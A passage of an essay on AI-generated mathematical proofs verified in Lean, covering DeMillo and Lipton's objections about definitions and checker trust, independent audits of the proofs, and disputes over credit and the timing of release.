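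Specialists will need a long time to absorb the 111 pages of new mathematics the proof relies on, but checking the derivation itself took very little effort. By 5 December the small independent site Go Check Yourself had reported, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), that it had rebuilt all 592 modules of the Lean proof and that two checking programs had accepted them. Latour thought that each round of a dispute makes dissent harder, but here the outsiders needed only a computer and some skill with Lean. Their check would have exposed a gap just as readily.

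### Objections to the new referee

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes knowledge through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. Their view is close to Latour's, though they don't use his terms. They wrote *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of which Lean had checked. In it, they ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker, and what use an unreadable proof is to anyone.

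DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the difficulty of definitions with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Euler had assumed solids without holes but did not state this, and mathematicians took about a century to say precisely which solids he meant. The Yang–Mills committee's experience supports their warning about definitions. But they also predict that formal definitions of interesting problems will never be confirmed as sound, whereas the committee settled the matter within a month.

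Their worry about the checker also has some basis. In the summer of 2026, people used AI agents to find bugs in Lean, and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed as verified. A separate checker called Nanoda also missed the error. Agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence if both miss the same errors. Fukui reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. People still have to trust something, as Latour would expect, but they now trust a short program that thousands of people are trying to break, which is better than trusting a single referee.

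DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say that an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all". A computer scientist who knows that the matrix exponent is 9/4, but hasn't read a page of the proof, can still stop looking for a general method that takes close to n² operations. They are right that such a proof teaches much less than a readable one. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from 32 mathematicians, takes a moderate position, recommending that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries of definitions.

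Checking a proof does not settle who deserves credit for it. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. In September, OpenAI announced that its system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Alpöge credited Claude with a decisive choice in the Riemann proof and said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. Latour's distinction between recruiting allies and assigning credit is useful here because a correct derivation does not show whose idea it was.

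People also decided who could see the work and when. The Yang–Mills committee at first withheld OpenAI's material while checking it, and many objected. The members still thought a short delay was worthwhile, but they conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

A proof may be ignored even if any computer could confirm it. Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines. Fukui notes that the kernel would have accepted the same proof from an unknown author, but that nobody can tell from this case whether as many people would have run it.
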